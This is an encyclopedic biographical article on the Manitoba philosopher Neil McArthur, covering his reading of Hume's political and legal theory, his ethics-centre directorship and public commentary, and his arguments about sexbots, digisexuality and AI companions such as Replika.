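# Neil McArthur's career from Hume scholarship to the ethics of technology

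## Who is Neil McArthur, and what posts has he held?

Neil McArthur is a professor of philosophy at the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg, Canada. He began as a scholar of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and wrote his dissertation and first book on Hume's political theory. His later work is mainly about the ethics of sex and of new technology. He writes about AI companions, which are chatbots people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, and about AI worship, which is religious devotion to an AI system, or to AI in general, as a higher power. He became director of the university's Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics in January 2016. Canadian news outlets have often asked him to comment on ethical disputes.

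McArthur came to study chatbots through his interest in sexuality and robots. In The Manitoban's *Autonomy, intimacy and ethics in a changing world* (2026), a profile in the student newspaper, he recalled that philosophers treated sexuality and technology as "special topics" at the edge of the discipline. When he began teaching, the university had no regularly scheduled courses on them. An earlier article, The Manitoban's *A digital love affair* (2024), traces his research to his prediction that "fairly realistic human-like robots" would soon be available as companions, helpers and partners. The robots ran into difficulties while chatbots such as ChatGPT advanced unexpectedly fast, and McArthur turned to chatbots.

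In September 2024 the University of Manitoba's president interviewed McArthur for a podcast episode, *Demystifying AI with artificial intelligence expert, Neil McArthur* (2024). Although the title describes him as an AI expert, when asked what AI is he replied that "if you want a technical answer, you're asking the wrong guy", and talked instead about the millions of people who were already talking to chatbots and forming relationships with them. He has no background in computer science, and interviewers come to him as an ethicist of intimacy.

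### Training and academic rank

The University of Manitoba's profile of McArthur lists, without dates, a first-class honours BA in philosophy from McGill University, an MA from the University of Western Ontario and a PhD from the University of Southern California. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives 2004 as the date of his dissertation, *Hume's Indissoluble Chain: Law, Commerce, and Sociability in David Hume's Political Theory*. In it, McArthur argues that Hume had standards by which to criticise existing institutions.

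At least one catalogue gives a different date, listing the dissertation as McArthur (2016), *Hume's indissoluble chain*. He cannot have finished it that year, because the University of Toronto Press published his book on Hume in 2007 and he was running an ethics centre by 2016. The same record lists the "University of Southern California Digital Library" in place of the university, so 2016 is most likely the year the library issued a digital copy.

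His promotion to full professor at Manitoba is harder to date. He was an associate professor in July 2016, according to *Head to the Fringe* (2016), an article on the university's news site, UM Today. An older University of Manitoba staff page, *Neil McArthur*, also gives that rank and describes his stage performances that summer as recent. The promotion therefore came later. A magazine byline from October 2023 calls him a professor of philosophy and ethics, but journalists often use "professor" for any rank, so the byline shows only that he had probably been promoted by then.

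### Films and a book on human rights

In these years McArthur also directed and produced the documentary *Land of Oil and Water* (2009) with Warren Cariou, a writer from northern Saskatchewan. The film follows Cariou, who learns that oil companies from Alberta are expanding into his homeland. According to VUCAVU's synopsis, he travels to the Cree and Dene community of La Loche and the Métis village of Buffalo Narrows to ask people about their hopes and fears, then crosses into Alberta to meet Indigenous people who have lived with oil sands developments for more than thirty years.

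*Land of Oil and Water* premiered at DOXA, a festival in Vancouver. The reviewer for *Geist* kept thinking of a shot in which a woman gathers up a grey web that melting, polluted snow has left on her lawn. Cariou and McArthur directed a second film, *Overburden*, on the same subject, the effects of oil extraction on Indigenous communities.

McArthur's work on human rights grew out of a lecture series in Winnipeg that inaugurated the new Canadian Museum for Human Rights and ran from September 2013 to May 2014. He edited the resulting book, *Fragile Freedoms: The Global Struggle for Human Rights* (Oxford University Press, 2017), with two Manitoba colleagues, the political theorist Steven Lecce and the bioethicist Arthur Schafer. According to the publisher's description in Law and Religion Forum's *Fragile Freedoms* (2017), Anthony Grayling and Steven Pinker use the opening chapters to trace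 human rights to a particular time and place and try to show how their emergence changed the world.

According to the rest of that description, on the bookseller Kinokuniya's site, Martha Nussbaum and Kwame Anthony Appiah argue about the philosophical foundations of human rights. John Borrows applies human rights to Indigenous peoples, Helena Kennedy to globalization and international law, and Germaine Greer to women. McArthur's written contribution was the introduction, credited jointly to him, Lecce and Schafer.

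### The Centre and its directorship

Applied ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions, such as those raised by a profession, a law or a technology. Medical ethics goes back to ancient Greece, but applied ethics arose as a field within the last fifty years or so, according to the Centre's account, which the university reprinted in UM Today's *Future direction for the Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics* (2015). The Centre attributes this mainly to technology, above all medical technology, since organ transplants, for example, forced doctors and legislators to decide what counts as death. The Centre is committed to full and free discussion of such questions, not to any set of answers.

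Arthur Schafer founded the Centre in 1986 and directed it for thirty years. In *A titan steps down* (2016), a tribute to his predecessor, McArthur wrote that Schafer attracted an endowment of roughly half a million dollars soon after founding the Centre. Schafer also campaigned for years to keep medical researchers independent of drug companies. He publicly defended the haematologist Nancy Olivieri when she fought to disclose the adverse effects of a drug under trial, and the drug company sued him for it.

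McArthur served under Schafer as associate director, but it is uncertain when he started. An undated biography on VUCAVU, a Canadian streaming service for independent film, gives him that title and mentions his 2007 book, so he held the post at some point after the book appeared. The bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces the posts of the three editors of *Fragile Freedoms*, including an associate director and a director of the Centre. These must be the posts McArthur and Schafer held before 2016, although the book came out a year after McArthur took over.

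McArthur presented his plans as a candidate on 8 October 2015 and became director of the Centre on 1 January 2016, the second person to hold the post. He had told UM Today that he wanted closer connections with "third sector groups", meaning charities and other non-profit bodies, and a higher profile for the Centre as a place of research.

Much of the Centre's work is awarding small grants and holding public events. Its website, which uses the name Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics, describes an annual research fellowship that gives a member of the university's teaching staff either release from three credit hours of teaching or up to $6,000 for research. The holder gives a public lecture afterwards. Two graduate students a year receive $4,000 each. The Imperial Oil Ethics Endowment Fund pays for these fellowships. UM Today's *Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics News Archive*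 mentions one student who worked on the rights of people forced across borders by climate change, and another who asked whether things that cannot feel, such as the Great Barrier Reef or the *Mona Lisa*, can have rights.

The Centre runs two competitions for high schools. The Glassen essay contest, which it sponsors with the philosophy department, has a $1,000 prize. The 2026 question was whether to forbid children and teenagers to play contact sports, given the risk of concussion. The Ethics Bowl is similar to a debating tournament, but teams respond to case studies by examining all sides of the question, and the organisers present it as a less confrontational alternative to debates. Eighteen Manitoba schools took part in February 2023, and the winners go on to a national round.

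Under McArthur, the Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics held public forums on current events and, increasingly, on his own interests. In February 2017, according to UM Today, it hosted a discussion of whether academics should boycott conferences in the United States over the US travel ban. A forum on sex education that March included his colleague Markie Twist. She and McArthur coined the word "digisexuality" for a sexual identity in which technology, not a human partner, is primary. More recent events have focused on politics. The Centre announced that Michael Ignatieff, the historian and former leader of the Liberal Party of Canada, would speak at the human rights museum in November 2026 as part of a series on authoritarianism.

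### Comment on local disputes

The Centre also makes its members available to journalists, which is how most people in Winnipeg will have come across McArthur. Some of the questions he is asked have little to do with his research. In December 2024 the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, invited him to discuss whether politicians should accept gifts such as concert tickets. A federal minister, Harjit Sajjan, had accepted Taylor Swift tickets from PAVCO, a state-owned company, and donated $1,500 to a food bank instead of paying for them. UM Today's notice of the CBC interview (2024) includes the question but not McArthur's answer.

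McArthur publicly explained his reasoning about a dispute over a towing contract, which UM Today (2024) dates to August 2024. The City of Winnipeg had sued Tartan Towing in June 2023, alleging that it had billed $1.1 million for tows that never happened, and Tartan countersued. While both cases were still before the courts, the firm won a new $18,480 contract to tow and store cars for the Winnipeg police. McArthur told the reporter for CTV News' *Controversial contract in tow for Winnipeg towing company* that the situation was very rare in city politics but not a conflict of interest. The law requires the city to take the most competitive bid from any eligible firm. A firm becomes ineligible only if the city debars it, for a serious breach of contract or after a conviction for trying to win a contract dishonestly, and the city had not debarred Tartan.

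This argument is only about what the rules required, not whether they are good rules. One city councillor, Markus Chambers, suggested that a firm in Tartan's position might need to be suspended while its case was before the courts.

In a December 2018 case, McArthur's argument went well beyond the rules. A downtown store owned by Manitoba Liquor & Lotteries, another state-owned company, had sold 103,553 bottles of sherry between 2015 and 2017, while a branch elsewhere in the city had sold 378. In a CBC report excerpted by UM Today (2018), he argued that the company knew from its own figures that it was "making money off people who have serious health problems", and was therefore failing a moral and legal duty. He added that it had not spent millions of dollars that the law required it to put into social responsibility, and he called for a community-based strategy in place of posters and billboards.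 The stores' side replied that the stores could not track chronic drinkers and that people have a right to buy products that may harm them. In most of his work McArthur defends adults' freedom to live as they choose, but he did not accept that reply here.

McArthur has also criticised politicians directly. Brian Pallister, then premier of Manitoba, confirmed that he had hired a private investigator to look into the opposition leader Wab Kinew before the 2019 provincial election. Pallister defended this as research, saying he had wanted to check a report about Kinew's criminal record before acting on it. In CTV News' *Manitoba premier confirms hiring private investigator to dig up info*, McArthur objected that anything outside the public domain that takes an investigator to find should be off-limits. He said that politicians who snoop into each other's private business undermine the working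 of democracy.

### Journalism, the stage and the Maclean's list

McArthur also writes for the press, including the Guardian, the Globe and Mail, Time, Fast Company and, above all, VICE, which describes him on its contributor page as a specialist in sexual ethics. In 2016 he wrote for VICE about a legal group that was trying to change the American definition of sexual consent, and about "ecosexuals", who believe that having sex with the earth could save it.

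In the same year he wrote and performed a one-man play, *Let Me Freeze Your Head*, at the fringe theatre festivals in Toronto and Winnipeg. He played a salesman, also called Neil, who tries to persuade the audience to have their heads cut off and frozen after death, in the hope of living again. He got the idea in Los Angeles, where he met leaders of the cryonics movement, which promotes such freezing. He found their ideas bizarre and fascinating, especially their belief in "extropy", a supposed principle that things inevitably get better. He told UM Today that he wanted "to really understand why people would be attracted to something like this". Some years later he brought much the same curiosity to AI worship. He said the hard part was learning to act and not lecture. Mooney on Theatre called the show a must-see in its review of the Toronto run (2016). The Manitoba Association of Playwrights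 shortlisted it for the Harry S. Rintoul Award, its prize for the best new Manitoba play at the Winnipeg festival.

In October 2023, the Canadian news magazine Maclean's published essays by "14 leading thinkers", including McArthur, predicting where AI would go (Maclean's, 2023). His university profile says the magazine named him one of Canada's fourteen leading thinkers on AI. That is fair to the magazine's wording, but the fourteen were invited contributors, and the magazine did not rank the country's experts. In his essay, *The sexbots are coming*, "sexbot", a word for a robot built for sex or intimacy, also covers chatbots designed for the purpose. That year he also received a merit award for research and creative work from the university and its faculty association, and created a graduate course on AI.

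### His position in December 2026

McArthur still described himself as director in July 2025, in the byline of *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn't judge* (2025). UM Today also called him director on 8 December 2025, when he spoke to the CBC about a plan to let Winnipeggers report illegal parking. That notice is weak evidence, because on the same day UM Today also called Schafer the director, although Schafer had stepped down ten years earlier.

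By late October 2026, and again in December, the Centre's website listed Simone Mahrenholz, a professor in the philosophy department, as acting director. The same page still lists McArthur as director in its advisory board section, and his university profile also describes him as the current director. The Centre's page doesn't give a date or reason for Mahrenholz's appointment.

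## What did McArthur argue about Hume's politics?

David Hume (1711–1776) wrote on knowledge, morals, religion, economics and history. According to *The Oxford Handbook of Hume*, many people consider him the greatest English-speaking philosopher. He never set out his politics in one book, so readers have to piece them together from *A Treatise of Human Nature*, his essays and his six-volume *History of England*.

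From his dissertation onwards, McArthur argued against the view that Hume had no standard for criticising existing institutions. Many readers had concluded that any scheme of rights would satisfy Hume as long as property and promises were secure. They based this on the *Treatise* and the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, and most philosophers read no further, as Ainslie (2009) observed in a review of McArthur's *David Hume's Political Theory*. In those two works Hume explains justice as a set of conventions. People respect each other's property and keep their promises because everyone is better off when everyone does so. He shows little interest there in whether one scheme of rights is better than another.

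### Why general laws work better

According to the abstract on PhilPeople, McArthur argues in the dissertation that for Hume the best society promotes three human ends: industry, knowledge and humanity. Industry includes not only work but also the active pursuit of intellectual and sensual pleasures. The "indissoluble chain" of the title comes from one of Hume's essays, where he writes that the three ends go together. People sharpen their minds through work and trade and become gentler by mixing with one another. Hume can use these ends to rank societies, but they do not identify the institutions that serve them.

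In *David Hume's legal theory* (2004), McArthur accepts that Hume is a conventionalist, someone who thinks that laws are conventions by which people coordinate their behaviour for the benefit of all. But he argues that Hume also thinks some systems of law coordinate people better than others. He therefore opposes the view that laws are like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where either choice is fine if everyone sticks to it. According to McArthur, Hume names two features that make a system of law better. These are convenience, which in Hume's vocabulary means roughly usefulness, and generality, which McArthur considers more important.

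In *Laws Not Men* (2005), McArthur distinguishes three ways in which a law can be general. A law is general in its wording if it describes classes of people and circumstances without picking out individuals, and general in its reach if it binds every official. It is general in its execution if it prescribes how officials must act, for instance by fixing the sentence for a given kind of offence. Later theorists of the rule of law, such as the English jurist A. V. Dicey, adopted many of the same criteria, and McArthur sees Hume as a step between Thomas Hobbes and these theorists.

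Hume's reason for wanting such laws comes from the *Treatise*, where he says people agreed to respect possessions to end quarrels over them. If judges could apply the rule differently in every case, according to what seemed most useful, the quarrels would continue.

### Civilized and barbarous government

The Whigs, the party that wanted to limit the power of the crown, praised republics with a favourite slogan, "a government of laws, not of men". Hume applied it to some monarchies as well, and McArthur interprets him as setting three conditions for such a government. The power to make laws must be separate from the power to apply them. The officials who apply them, whom Hume calls magistrates, must be subordinate to the lawmaker and have as little discretion as possible. Finally, the laws must keep working whatever the talents or intentions of the people in office, which requires fixed rules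 of succession. In Hume's sense, a government that meets these conditions is civilized, and one that leaves matters to the discretion of rulers and officials is barbarous. Both words describe institutions here, not the manners of the people.

In a barbarous monarchy, such as Hume's example of imperial Russia, the king gives each judge, tax collector and provincial governor his full authority to use as they like. Hume calls the subjects of such governments slaves "in the full and proper sense of the word", which seems to imply that they may rebel, since he allows resistance to enormous tyranny. McArthur thinks Hume was exaggerating. Hume believed that nearly all governments in history had been barbarous, and nothing else in his writings suggests that he thought nearly all of them deserved to be overthrown. McArthur therefore distinguishes two levels of security. A barbarous government gives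 people some protection from one another, which is enough to make it legitimate, but only a civilized government also protects them from its own officials.

McArthur explains why people need the second kind of protection by drawing on a passage in Hume's *Treatise* about how people judge when no rule binds them. The need is not obvious, because a few pages later Hume writes that magistrates are content with their position and have no stake in most disputes, so they have every reason to be just.

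The same dispute over an estate could come to court in two kingdoms, each with an absolute king. In Hume's example, one claimant is a rich fool without a family, and the judge's enemy. The other is poor and sensible, has many children, and is the judge's friend. If the rich man has the better legal title, he gets the estate in the first kingdom, where the law requires the judge to consider only the title. In the second kingdom, the judge decides case by case and gives it to the poor man. The judge need not be corrupt to do this. Hume writes that he himself would do his utmost to get the estate for the poor man even if he cared only about the public interest. But landowners in the second kingdom then hold their land only as long as no judge, good or bad, prefers somebody else. McArthur calls this problem "the perils of discretion".

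Hume would call only the first kingdom civilized, although both kings are equally above the law. He writes that nothing limits a civilized king except "custom, example, and the sense of his own interest". Many republicans of the time called any such king a tyrant. Hume replies that the king is so remote from his subjects that they hardly feel their dependence on him. McArthur points out that this cannot be the whole answer, since the tyrants in Hume's *History* were just as remote.

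McArthur proposes that a civilized king is distant from his subjects in function, because he makes laws and leaves others to apply them. When he writes a rule about inheritance, he has no particular claimants in front of him and so no friend to favour. He becomes dangerous when he starts to judge cases himself, as English monarchs could in the Star Chamber. That court had unlimited discretion to fine and imprison, and the monarch, if present, was the sole judge. Ordinary people, however, deal with local officials all the time. Hume thought arbitrary power worst when "contracted into a small compass", and McArthur considers this attention to local oppression Hume's original contribution to the subject.

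Susato (2009), reviewing the 2007 book for the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, was not convinced. He found its contrast between barbarous and civilized too rough. He wrote that Hume ranked civilized monarchies below republics because republics work more regularly and predictably, while McArthur explains the ranking only by the king being above the law. He also wanted more textual evidence that Hume's civilized king confines himself to making laws. If everything depends on the king's prudence in doing so, he argued, then it is not a matter of constitution or the rule of law.

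*Laws Not Men*, which covers much of the same ground as the book, answers part of this by explaining how republics differ from monarchies. A republic may start out with as few laws as a barbarous monarchy, but it must restrain its magistrates in time or lose its liberty. One reason, McArthur suggests, is that an assembly cannot function if officials can prosecute its members for what they propose. A barbarous king is under no such pressure and may never become a lawgiver. This is a good reason to think republics are more reliable, although McArthur doesn't use it to rank the two.

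Susato has the better case on the king's prudence. Hume does write of kings who become legislators, but these passages show only that a civilized king makes laws, not that he does nothing else. McArthur admits that Hume "fails to spell it out clearly" and gives two different accounts of what keeps the king out of court. In one it is the nature of the office, and in the other the king "recognizes that his task is to craft laws", which sounds very much like personal prudence.

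McArthur's third condition, that the laws work whoever is in power, ought to solve the problem. He describes how a strong king such as Edward I first imposes general laws on the barons, and how the laws later last because people have grown attached to them. But in England, his main example, he says this happened only after the Commons had become a real political force and the king no longer ruled alone. Hume also wrote that all absolute governments "must very much depend on the administration", and he made no exception for civilized ones. McArthur suspects that Hume did not want to complicate a short essay, which is possible but a guess.

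### What gives law its authority

In *David Hume and the Common Law of England* (2005), McArthur considered whether the authority of laws depends on where they came from. Earlier scholars had placed Hume close to common lawyers such as the judge Edward Coke, who held that English law drew its authority from ancient custom. Opponents of the common lawyers, such as Robert Filmer, traced all law to the will of a sovereign. McArthur argues that Hume thought both sides were wrong to look to the law's origins. For Hume, a legal system has authority if it protects property reliably and fairly, and a law that goes against all the interests of society loses its authority, however old it is.

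Hume's history of English law conflicts with Coke's. Hume thought English law effectively began with the Norman Conquest, when William replaced the Saxon system of property with a feudal one, and he credited later improvements largely to France and to clergy trained in Roman law. He thought that even the barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 had probably been encouraged by the example of French barons. He valued the charter for its content, above all the articles that opened the king's courts to everyone and let free people dispose of their goods as they wished. Coke believed the charter mostly declared existing laws, so its authority came from custom. McArthur notes that Hume reversed this relationship by calling the charter the "sure rule" by which people were to test every custom.

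The same disagreement extends to judges. The common lawyers expected judges to develop the law gradually, through an expertise that laymen lacked, while Hume wanted legislators to do it openly and in advance. To make convictions easier, the courts under Charles II merged two kinds of treason that a statute had kept separate. They had plenty of precedents, but Hume wrote that passing a new law would have been better.

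Hume did not think legislators could foresee everything. Where several rules fit a case about equally well, he wrote, a judge's decision often depends more on "taste and imagination" than on solid argument. McArthur treats a complete system of general laws as an ideal that can guide reform even if no country ever reaches it.

### From law to commerce and knowledge

In *David Hume's Political Theory* (2007), McArthur combined these arguments into an account of how societies develop, which begins with law. Once general laws restrain officials, people can count on keeping what they earn, and commerce can advance, bringing science and learning with it. Learning also affects law, because a ruler needs some learning to see why general laws are necessary. Accidents of history can speed up or delay the whole process. Most of this theory is not in the *Treatise*, and Ainslie counted McArthur's bringing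 together of the essays and the *History* to explain Hume's conception of political life among the book's great accomplishments.

The account also bears on the eighteenth-century debate over luxury. The writers McArthur calls "civic moralists" thought that a good constitution needs virtuous citizens, and many people at the time feared that luxury would corrupt them. In Susato's summary of the book, McArthur's Hume instead believes that a well-designed constitution produces good citizens. On this reading, Hume could welcome luxury because it encouraged industry.

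Ainslie's one complaint was that McArthur underplays religion. In the *History*, Hume repeatedly describes how religious passions lead people to disregard their own interest, and with it justice. This is a serious gap, since the theory relies on people noticing that secure property benefits them. Ainslie hoped for a sequel on the subject. McArthur eventually wrote about religion and public life, but in connection with AI rather than Hume.

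### A "precautionary conservative"

Scholars have long disagreed about whether Hume was a conservative or a liberal. McArthur calls him a "precautionary conservative". In McArthur's account, Hume judges governments by universal standards and wants them to improve, which more traditional conservatives would not accept. But he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a reform, so he thinks radical change is usually unwise. He prefers to change one law at a time and correct mistakes as people feel their effects. McLachlan (2008), in a review for *Political Studies Review*, wrote that this Hume is "nearer to being a liberal and a reformer" than most people suppose.

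The universal standards are the more controversial part of the label. Richard Dees and Donald Livingston had argued that, for Hume, people can understand politics only through the customs of a particular society. McArthur replies that one can respect a society's customs and still demand that it get rid of the barbarous ones. Kow finds this reply persuasive in *On the Use of History for Political Theory*.

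Susato doubted that the label explains much. He wrote that no political philosopher would admit to being doctrinaire, and that "precautionary" is already a word of praise. McArthur's 2013 handbook chapter "Reform and Revolution", whose abstract is on PhilPeople, gives this doubt some support. It describes a broad consensus in favour of gradual reform among British thinkers of the century after 1688. If so, caution alone does not set Hume apart from them.

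Hume was also not always cautious. In the common-law paper, McArthur describes Hume's approval of James I, who replaced Ireland's customary law with English law. Hume wrote that Ulster soon became the "best cultivated and most civilized" province on the island. McArthur calls the change a radical reform, and it hardly seems precautionary. Perhaps Hume thought people should be cautious only about changing institutions that already work tolerably well. In his handbook chapter *Hume's Political Philosophy* (2016), McArthur uses more ordinary terms, allowing that Hume's approach to social change "may fairly be called conservative" and adding that Hume supported gradual reforms that did not threaten stability.

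### Local prejudice and engaged cosmopolitanism

The Irish case also raises a question about Hume's moral theory. Hume thought that when people judge someone's character, they try to correct for their own position by setting aside what the person has done for them and considering how someone with that character affects the people around them. He called this taking up a general point of view. In *Cosmopolitanism and Hume's general point of view* (2014), McArthur finds this account of moral judgement attractive but warns that people who correct for their private interests may still share the prejudices of everyone they know. Their considered judgements will then only repeat what their society already believes.

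McArthur argues that Hume had a reply, which he names "engaged cosmopolitanism". People can escape local prejudice if they live in an open, commercial society with equitable laws. Bernard Mandeville had defended luxury and trade earlier in the century, but McArthur thinks he did so by abandoning morality altogether. Hume could defend them on moral grounds because he considered commerce a precondition of moral development. On this view, liberal institutions also have a moral basis, because they help people judge better as well as making them richer and safer.

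A critic could object that this is circular, since the people who conclude that commercial societies produce the best judges are themselves members of commercial societies. Others think such readings give commerce too large a place. Glowienka, in *David Hume: Unwitting Cosmopolitan?*, argues that interpreters who derive Hume's cosmopolitanism from his views on trade make it less demanding than it is, and that sympathy and duty are central to it. This objection applies less to McArthur's reading than to some others, because in his reading trade matters for its effect on people's moral judgement.

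*Hume's Cultural Bigotry* (2025), in the *Journal of Modern Philosophy*, argues that scholars appalled by one notorious footnote have largely overlooked Hume's bigotry about other cultures. Hume lived in a trading nation whose system of liberty he considered the most perfect ever compatible with government. If he kept such prejudices there, commerce and fair laws are not enough to remove them. This does not refute McArthur, who claims only that commerce and fair laws make an escape possible. But Hume's bigotry does make his verdict on Ireland difficult to assess, because he reached the same conclusion as the conquerors while applying what he took to be a universal standard.

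## Why did he turn to sex and technology, and what does he argue?

McArthur was still publishing on Hume when he began to write about sex. In July 2014, the same year as his paper on cosmopolitanism, he predicted in UM Today's *Sex with robots, the moral and legal implications* (2014) that people would immediately be ready to use new forms of robotics to build sexbots. The article already described him as a frequent writer on the ethics of sexuality.

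He was drawn to sexuality and technology because other philosophers neglected them, and he taught both in special-topics courses until the university added courses on them to its calendar. He told The Manitoban he was not surprised that these courses were popular, because in these areas moral theory applies to problems people actually have, such as coping with loneliness or forming an identity. He says the deeper subject of his research is autonomy, meaning how people make meaningful choices in circumstances shaped by law, culture and technology.

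### Sexual autonomy

McArthur's principle is that adults' intimate choices deserve respect if they harm no one else and everyone involved gives informed consent. It is close to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In his podcast interview with the University of Manitoba's president, McArthur said that he teaches it as a general principle, with two caveats. The first is that people should always know what they are getting into, including whether a chatbot is manipulating them. The second is that the principle covers only adults, and many chatbot users are very young.

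McArthur (2017) applied it to a harder case in *Relationships between university professors and students*, arguing that adults have a fundamental right to intimate relationships without interference. University bans on all relationships between professors and students must therefore meet a high standard, and he thinks they fail it. But Times Higher Education's *Philosopher deplores student-academic sexual relationship bans* quotes him calling such relationships "invariably complicated and perilous".

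Five academics replied in *There is no liberal right to sex with students* (Times Higher Education, 2017). They agreed that sexual freedom is a basic right, but asked whether it should apply where one person has authority over the other. They pointed out that doctors who have sex with patients face sanctions, as do lawyers who sleep with clients.

The comparison is a good one, but it supports a narrower rule than a blanket ban. The rule against doctors sleeping with patients covers only their own patients. A university could likewise forbid relationships only between professors and the students they teach. Many already have similar rules. According to *Professors Dating Students, Professors Harassing Students* (2018), an article on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, they prohibit relationships that create a conflict of interest, or require disclosure where the lines of authority are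 less clear. The five academics were also thinking of students in the professor's own department, which is a harder case because a professor may have influence over a student he has never taught.

McArthur moved from individual disputes to the whole field of sexual ethics with *The Ethics of Sex: An Introduction* (Routledge, 2022), listed on PhilPeople's *University of Manitoba Department of Philosophy* page. That year he also contributed the chapter "Sex and Technology" to the eighth edition of the anthology *The Philosophy of Sex*. He is now working on a book about the history of sexual liberty, from ancient and early modern political thought to the upheavals of the twentieth century. He treats sexual liberation as a long and disputed project of philosophers, lawmakers and activists, rather than the sudden modern breakthrough many people see.

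### The case for sexbots

McArthur and John Danaher, a philosopher who writes on law and technology, edited *Robot Sex* (Danaher and McArthur, 2017), a collection of fifteen essays for and against sex with robots. McArthur's chapter, "The Case for Sexbots", opens the part that defends sex robots.

His defence of sexbots starts from the idea that sex is good for people and that many cannot have it with a human partner. Some have no partner, and others have one who is ill or has a different sex drive. A robot could give them part of what they are missing. If it harms no one else, he sees reason to welcome it rather than just tolerate it.

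Feminist critics argue that using sex robots harms other people. In *Building better sex robots*, Danaher summarises their view that sexbots objectify and subordinate women and are likely to promote misogynistic attitudes to sex, and that governments may therefore need to ban or restrict them. A man who gets used to a partner that looks like a woman and never refuses may come to expect the same of women. McArthur cannot answer this by appealing to the user's autonomy, because the people at risk are third parties who did not consent to the risk.

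In his chapter *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), Danaher breaks reasoning of this kind into two steps: the robots represent something bad, such as a woman who is always available, and this symbolism has bad effects in the world. He thinks both steps are open to doubt, since designers can change what the robots represent and the effects are uncertain. He later recommended responding to bad sexbots as feminist pornographers had responded to bad pornography, by producing alternatives. In another chapter, *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg concluded that a general campaign is unwarranted but that some of the concerns are legitimate.

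In his critical review *Confronting Emerging New Technology*, McClelland (2017) questioned the whole project and wrote of the "alleged advent" of the technology. His doubt was fair, since two years later McArthur, writing with Markie Twist, admitted that sex robots did not really exist yet and called the prototypes "incredibly creepy". As long as hardly anyone owns a sexbot, researchers cannot find out whether owners treat women worse. The critics have not proved their objection, and McArthur has not shown that sexbots are harmless. He has also conceded that technology could affect how people think about consent with human partners.

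### Digisexuality

In the week he launched *Robot Sex*, McArthur also published a paper with Twist in the journal *Sexual and Relationship Therapy*. It introduced the idea of digisexuality, and media from the *Independent* to Breitbart covered it.

The idea depends on a distinction between two waves of sexual technology. In *What the heck are digisexuals?*, McArthur explained that first-wave technologies, such as Tinder and Snapchat, connect people with human partners in new ways, while second-wave technologies, such as sexbots and virtual reality, allow people to do without one. He expected second-wave technologies to differ in kind from sex toys or online pornography. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines, had found that people bond intensely with objects that seem to respond to them, and virtual reality can make users react as though events were really happening.

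McArthur and Twist predicted that over the coming decades more and more people would find sex and partnership entirely with artificial agents or in virtual environments, and that a new sexual identity would emerge as a result. They wrote that many therapists knew little about these technologies or their social, legal and ethical implications, and had few guidelines to work from. They urged therapists to prepare for clients who use these technologies and to help individuals and couples make informed choices.

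They also expected digisexuals to face stigma, as gay people, bisexuals, asexuals and people who practise BDSM had before them. McArthur thinks society condemns each new identity and later regrets doing so, and that it could skip the condemnation. The comparison is a good reason to distrust disgust, which has been a poor guide in the past, but it isn't evidence that the technology is safe. It also leaves out the fact that a digisexual's partner may be a product whose maker can alter it at any time.

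The 2017 paper offers a concept and a forecast but doesn't count digisexuals. Counting them would be hard because the definition has varied. In 2017 the term meant someone who felt no need for physical intimacy with human partners. McArthur's article with Twist, *For the love of technology! Sex robots and virtual reality* (2019), kept this narrow sense but added a broad one, the use of advanced technologies in sex and relationships generally. By the broad definition, almost anyone who has used a dating app takes part in digisexuality. In 2024 McArthur said that digisexuals might also be involved with humans, as long as technology was the essential medium.

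*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions, offers some indirect evidence about the forecast. Only 1.1% of the posts explicitly reported replacing human relationships with AI, while 4.1% came from people whose human partners knew about the AI. The real share of replacements could be higher, since 72.1% of posts came from people who were single or did not mention a partner. The figures also describe what people do rather than how they see themselves, which is what digisexuality is about.

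### AI companions

The robots were slow to arrive, and people fell in love with chatbots instead. An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a character. It runs on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On Replika, an app launched in 2017, users design an avatar and choose whether it is a friend, a sibling, a mentor or a spouse. On Character.AI, they create a character or pick one made by another user. Many people use an ordinary chatbot for the same purpose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that a third of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

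In an October 2023 *Maclean's* essay, McArthur predicted that sophisticated bots for "relationships, sex, intimacy and marriage" would arrive within a year or two. A year later he thought he had been too cautious, since such bots already existed. He expected a wide range of users, including widows and widowers, people recovering from abusive relationships and queer people exploring their identities. He also wanted sex education to cover relationships with AI, arguing that teaching abstinence would work no better here than elsewhere.

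The essay opens with what happened to Replika's users in February 2023. The app's free version offered only friendship, while paying users could have a romantic partner and erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection agency then barred Replika from processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The company removed the sexual functions, and the bots began to change the subject or respond as if they didn't understand when users flirted with them. Many users felt they had lost a partner overnight. UnHerd (2023) quoted a man in Denver who thought of his chatbot as his wife and called her "a shell of her former self". After an outcry, the company restored the functions for people who had created their bots before the change.

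McArthur told The Manitoban that the episode was "a really good case study" in the risks of AI companions. The users had chosen freely and, as far as anyone knows, had harmed nobody. But respect for their choices did not protect them, because the company controlled their companions.

McArthur made his fullest case for accepting relationships with AI in a July 2025 article for The Conversation. The futurist Jaron Lanier had recommended "a pessimistic estimate about the likelihood of human degradation" once people routinely fall in love with AI. McArthur replied that such relationships can be "beneficial and healthy" and that things will mostly be fine. He argued that most people have many relationships that meet different needs, so someone can get affirmation from a chatbot and still look to humans to challenge them. Human relationships carry risks too, and distress in them is strongly associated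 with mental illness. He did not believe AI lovers would replace human ones.

He admitted serious risks. The apps have terrible privacy policies, chatbots can encourage destructive behaviour, and one may have played a part in a teenager's suicide. Companies can shut down or change their terms without warning. He wanted governments to hold companies accountable when their chatbots encourage harm, to require better privacy protection, and to consider restricting young people's access or controlling how bots behave with them. He also called for public education and school lessons that do not shame young users. But he proposed no specific rule against sudden withdrawal, such as a required notice period, although he had been writing about the Replika episode for two years.

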